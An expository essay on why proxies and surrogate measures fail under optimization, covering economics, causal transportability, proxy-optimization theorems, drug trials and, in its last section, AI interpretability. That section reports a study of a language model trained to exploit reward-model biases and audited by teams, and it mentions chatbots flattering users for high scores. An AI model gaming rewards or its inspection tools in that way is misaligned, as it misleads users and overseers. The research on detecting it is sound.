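### When people respond to the policy

People are harder to predict than gases because they change their behaviour when they expect a new policy. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relations estimated under one policy may therefore fail under another, an argument now known as the *Lucas critique*. The standard illustration is inflation and unemployment. Suppose that, in percentage points,

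unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

In a country where inflation has varied around 2%, people expect 2%. In the records, each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment, so a government that extends this trend will expect 8% inflation to cut unemployment from 5% to 2%. It may do so briefly, but once people expect 8%, unemployment returns to 5% and inflation is still high. Unemployment depended throughout on the gap between actual and expected inflation, but the government could not have learned the effect of expectations from the records because expectations had never changed.

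Lucas advised modeling people's aims and information, which are more likely to survive a change of policy than the habits they produce. A teacher who knows that pupils want good marks and free evenings can predict that they will start copying answers once the tests take up too much time, even if nobody has copied yet.

An intervention can also change a society in ways that nobody's model includes. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008), retells what happened after an irrigation project in a Malaysian village. The project let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first both landowners and labourers gained. But landowners now had to harvest quickly, so they began to rent machines instead of hiring their neighbours. They also had less reason to provide the feasts, bonuses and lenient tenancies that had secured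 them workers. A correct description of the village before the project would have become wrong afterwards, and a one-season trial might have looked like a complete success.

### Carrying a result to another population

Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, give a formal account of what must stay the same. A causal effect is *transportable* if we can learn it from experiments in one population and transfer it to a second population that we can only observe. Their method starts with a causal diagram and marks every place where the two populations might differ.

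Suppose a trial at one school finds that practice tests raise marks by 10 points for pupils whose teachers go through the answers, and by 2 points for the others. Three quarters of the pupils have such teachers, so the average gain is 8 points. At a second school, only one quarter do. If the schools differ in nothing else that matters, the expected gain there is

0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 points

But if the second school has equally good teachers and uses a stricter definition of "going through the answers", the expected gain is still 8 points and the adjustment is a mistake. Both explanations fit the same figures, so the school has to know why its figures differ from the first school's. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) draws the same distinction between populations that differ in age and populations with the same ages in which another variable depends on age differently.

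Populations may also differ in a step between the intervention and the outcome. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) discusses free bed nets, which prevent malaria only if people hang them properly. In some places people have used them for fishing. Suppose 10% of people who sleep under a net catch malaria in a year, compared with 40% of people who do not. If 80% of recipients in one region hang their nets, 16% will catch malaria. If only 30% hang them in another region, 31% will. We can apply the first region's 10% and 40% rates to the second as long as no hidden factor affects both net use and infection, but we need the second region's own figure for net use.

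Under the general criterion in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, an effect is transportable to a new population exactly when we can rewrite it so that the differences between the two populations enter only through quantities we can observe in the new one without an experiment. Otherwise, we need an experiment there or further assumptions.

We can treat a system under stronger optimization as a new population. If optimization changes only how often familiar situations occur, we can reweight the old results, as developers do when they calculate the effect of a small change in a chatbot's answers. Reweighting will not help if optimization changes how the proxy produces the goal. We also cannot observe the new population before the optimization starts, just as we cannot observe the effect of bed nets in the second region if nobody there has received one.

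### Predicting failure from limited resources

Knowing how a system works can also show that a proxy will fail. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes that people care about, each with a lowest possible value. Resources are limited, so beyond some point an optimizer can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes. The paper's first theorem is that if the optimizer settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there.

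The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the optimizer had finished while some omitted attribute was still above its minimum. It could lower that attribute slightly without affecting the proxy, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the optimizer had not finished.

In their example, a company that recommends content wants ad revenue, high-quality engagement, diverse content and a healthy community. The goal is the sum of the four, and because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and quality, which are easier to measure. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the company starts with high diversity and well-being. Optimization could then go as follows:

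| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The reversal would not be visible in early data, as with the pupil who ran out of free hours, but someone who knew that the four attributes compete for the same attention could predict it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the goal's gain from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. The proxy is a sensible choice at the start, when revenue and quality are seven times as sensitive as diversity and well-being. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and optimizing the same proxy further does harm. They also prove that optimizing a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes will improve the goal up to some point, provided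 the optimizer wastes no resources. People could therefore keep changing the proxy as the sensitivities change.

The first theorem does not show that the final state is bad, because the omitted attributes might hardly matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition, *compactness*. Roughly, it requires that anyone who keeps trading one attribute for another eventually runs out of resources or pushes the goal below any given level. If it holds, fully optimizing the proxy makes the goal arbitrarily low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

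Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. Suppose we value happiness x and beauty y equally, so the goal is x + y. Neither can be negative, and resources limit them to

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best state has happiness (x) and beauty (y) both at log₂ 10, or about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An optimizer that maximizes happiness alone sets y to 0 and x to log₂ 19, for a total of 4.25. That is a loss if we started at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but a gain if we started at (2, 2), with a total of 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not tell us whether optimization will leave us worse off than before. The lower limit of 0 on beauty keeps the total from falling further. If beauty could fall to −1, the total would end at 3.29, and we would lose from either starting point.

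Compactness is too strong a condition because no goal with a worst possible value satisfies it. We could rescale x + y to lie between 0 and 1 without changing how it ranks states. The optimizer would do the same damage, but compactness would no longer hold.

Neth proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*, which holds when some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. When it holds, fully maximizing the proxy must leave us worse off. It holds at (3, 3), where no state without beauty can match the present total of 6, and fails at (2, 2). To apply it, we need to know roughly how good things are now and how much the omitted attribute matters, but not the exact form of the goal.

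As Neth points out, the theorem also covers a proxy that merely correlates with the goal. If the goal is x alone and the proxy is y alone, full optimization drives the goal to its minimum, however strong the correlation was. But the theorem assumes that the optimizer can give up x to get more y. Whether this is possible depends on the mechanism connecting the proxy and the goal. If every practice test unavoidably produced some learning, a school could not give many tests and produce no learning.

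The remedies also need information that people may not have. Neth objects that changing the proxy as sensitivities change requires measuring every attribute, and people use proxies because they cannot do that. He suggests stopping when the goal begins to fall, which requires knowing only whether the goal is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to tell if the harm comes late or could have other causes.

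A proxy can fail even when it rewards a real step towards the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at an intermediate state or go on to its final goal. After reaching the goal, it must spend a long time in a state where it earns little reward. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the intermediate state, an agent that maximizes its average reward stays there permanently.

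### Three surrogates in medicine

Medicine provides some of the best evidence on proxies, because researchers can randomize thousands of patients and count deaths. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors reasoned that the extra beats could set off a fatal rhythm, so drugs that suppressed them should save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two such drugs, encainide and flecainide (Echt et al., 1991). The trial randomized patients only if a drug had first suppressed their extra beats. After an average of ten months, 8.3% of the patients on the drugs had died, compared with 3.5% of those on placebo.

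In the preliminary phase, the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in the same patients who took part in the trial. This result therefore differs from cases of the surrogate paradox in which a drug improves the surrogate on average but worsens it for the patients who need it most. The likely explanation is that the drugs also slow electrical signals in damaged heart muscle, which can itself cause a fatal rhythm.

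HDL cholesterol also seemed to have a mechanism for preventing heart attacks. People with more HDL have fewer of them, and HDL particles carry cholesterol away from artery walls. In the ILLUMINATE trial (Barter et al., 2007), all the patients took a statin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half also took torcetrapib, which raised HDL by 72%. More patients died in the torcetrapib group. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, so that harm might have hidden a benefit from the extra HDL. But dalcetrapib, a related drug without a comparable effect on blood pressure, raised HDL by about 30% in a 2012 trial of nearly 16,000 patients and did not reduce heart attacks or other major events.

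LDL cholesterol has been a much more reliable proxy. The Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study, published in 1994, gave patients with heart disease either the statin simvastatin or a placebo for about five years.

| Trial | Patients | Change in the surrogate | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia suppression | 1,498 | Extra beats suppressed | 63 | 26 |
| ILLUMINATE | 15,067 | HDL up 72% | 93 | 59 |
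| Scandinavian simvastatin | 4,444 | LDL down 35% | 182 | 256 |

Simvastatin's success alone would not be enough to establish the mechanism, because the drug might have worked by some other route. But ezetimibe, which blocks the absorption of cholesterol in the gut, later reduced heart attacks and strokes by about as much as the statin trials would predict from its effect on LDL. In a 2017 trial, evolocumab, which helps the liver remove LDL from the blood, lowered the typical patient's LDL from 92 to 30 mg/dL, and the rate of major cardiovascular events fell from 11.3% to 9.8% in about two years. It did not reduce deaths over that short period. These drugs have different side effects, so their shared benefit probably comes from lowering LDL.

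The evidence supports LDL as a cause of heart disease, but it does not guarantee that every drug that lowers LDL is safe, because each new drug can also have effects that don't act through LDL. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by about 25%, yet more patients died with it than without it.

All three surrogates had a plausible mechanism before the large trials. In the case of extra heartbeats, doctors had observed that the drugs suppressed the beats and that patients with fewer beats lived longer. They had not tested whether suppressing the beats prevented deaths, and it did not. A mechanism can also be much less reliable than its individual steps. If it has five steps and each has an independent 90% chance of working under new conditions, the chance that all five will work is only 59%.

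### The extrapolator's circle

People learn mechanisms from limited data too, so relying on a mechanism still requires extrapolation. But the extrapolation can be easier, because people can often test the parts of a mechanism in places where they cannot test the whole. For example, an engineer can bend a sample of steel, and a researcher can check whether an insecticide kills local mosquitoes. Each test covers a limited range of conditions, but a new situation may be inside the tested range for every part even when it is outside the tested range for the whole.

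A more specific objection is that we need some way to know that the mechanism operates in the new situation. Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle*. Suppose we know that a chemical causes cancer in rats and want to know whether it does so in humans. The rats are a good guide only if the relevant mechanism is the same in both species. But if we knew the whole mechanism in humans, we would already have our answer without studying rats.

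We cannot solve this problem by assuming that the two species are similar unless we know of a difference. As Trott notes, that would make extrapolation easier to justify the less we know. Steel's own answer is *comparative process tracing*, in which we work out the mechanism in the animals, find the stages where the species are most likely to differ, and compare only those. If every effect of the chemical must pass through one late stage, comparing that stage may be enough, because any earlier difference that mattered would show up there.

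Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould. It causes liver cancer in rats, but researchers had not found this in mice. People exposed to it have more liver cancer, but many of them also have hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. The first phase of the body's processing of aflatoxin is similar in all three species. In the second phase, mice detoxify it much more effectively than rats or humans do. Aflatoxin also caused the same kind of mutation in rats and in human cells in the laboratory. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide to its effects in humans, without giving anyone aflatoxin or tracing the whole process in humans.

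*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* supports Steel's emphasis. It compares four strategies for extrapolation, with the development of statins as one case, and concludes that a strategy is more reliable the more directly it establishes that the mechanisms are similar. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) calls Steel's account the best so far but suggests that some successful extrapolations may not need process tracing.

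Khosrowi argues that the reply works less well for new policies. In the aflatoxin case, people had been exposed and some had cancer, so researchers were looking for the cause of something that had already happened. He calls this *attributive* extrapolation. Policymakers usually need *predictive* extrapolation, where nobody in the new population has yet experienced the intervention. If a region has never had bed nets, its health records don't show whether people there would hang them. Khosrowi recommends gathering other kinds of evidence, for example by asking residents what they would do with a net. He accepts that their answers may be unreliable, because people can be overconfident or have reasons to mislead.

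Optimizing a proxy harder than before is predictive extrapolation, so this criticism fully applies to it. Still, the circle is often less of a problem for proxies than for poisons, because people can try a small part of the new regime, as the school could with a few volunteers. This trial is an experiment in the target population, so it does not answer the philosophical objection, but it is a far smaller undertaking than a year of compulsory tests. Knowing the mechanism makes the trial more useful because the school knows what to check. It can find out within days whether the volunteers still work out the answers themselves, instead of waiting for their exam results.

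### Proxies as feedback control

*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues in its abstract that a correlation between a proxy and a goal does not show whether improvements in the proxy continue to match improvements in the goal, which it considers the important question. It instead treats optimization as a *feedback control system*, which repeatedly adjusts one quantity in response to another.

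Weinberger's example is the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine. The engine spins two balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close a valve, which lets in less steam. When a factory connects another loom and the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve lets in more. The engine's speed still varies slightly with the load, and those small changes move the valve. Weinberger argues that engineers and philosophers often misdescribe the governor as keeping the speed constant, when it actually matches the supply of steam to the demand. If someone held the speed fixed from outside, the arms would stop moving and the supply would no longer follow the demand.

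The engine's speed is therefore a useful signal only while it can still respond to the load. The same is true of many proxies. A teacher can learn from exam marks while they depend on what pupils know, but not if she chooses the marks herself.

The proposal correctly identifies what to check during optimization. For small changes in how often a chatbot gives each answer, the matching condition amounts to a positive covariance between proxy and goal under the current policy. But the abstract reports no experiments, and a match, like that covariance, supports only the next small step. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* also describes optimization as feedback, and it argues that this feedback creates pressure that pushes an imperfect proxy away from the goal. To predict when the proxy will actually move away, people still need to know what connects it to the goal.

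### Looking inside AI systems

Developers can at least inspect the network that produces an AI system's behaviour. *Interpretability* research tries to explain how a network's internal computations produce its outputs. If it succeeded fully, developers could tell whether a chatbot earns high scores by being right or by flattering its users, and so whether more training on those scores would help.

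In a 2025 experiment at the AI company Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded could also study the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only talk to it. The result suggests that this access helps, but the successful teams used several methods, so their success can't be attributed to interpretability alone.

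A 2025 study by researchers at Google DeepMind tested extrapolation more directly. *Sparse autoencoders* break a network's activity into many separate features, in the hope that each will have a clear meaning. The researchers used these features to detect kinds of harmful requests that were missing from the training data. A much simpler method, which fits a single linear formula to the network's activity, did better. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a forum review of later work on interpretability, argues that sparse autoencoders can still reveal unexpected factors inside a model. It also reports that the researchers whose work it discusses consider proxy tasks a reasonable way to get feedback on interpretability methods. Using proxy tasks is a practical way to make progress, but success on them is again only correlated with the understanding that developers want.

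Even a correct explanation of how a network works may not hold after further training, because training changes the network. Newton's law, by contrast, applies to distant planets because gravity works the same way there. An explanation of how a chatbot chose its answers last month may be wrong about the chatbot that the next round of optimization produces. Developers would have to examine the network again as training proceeds. They would also have to avoid training it to score well on the tools they use to examine it, since the tools' output would then become another proxy under optimization.
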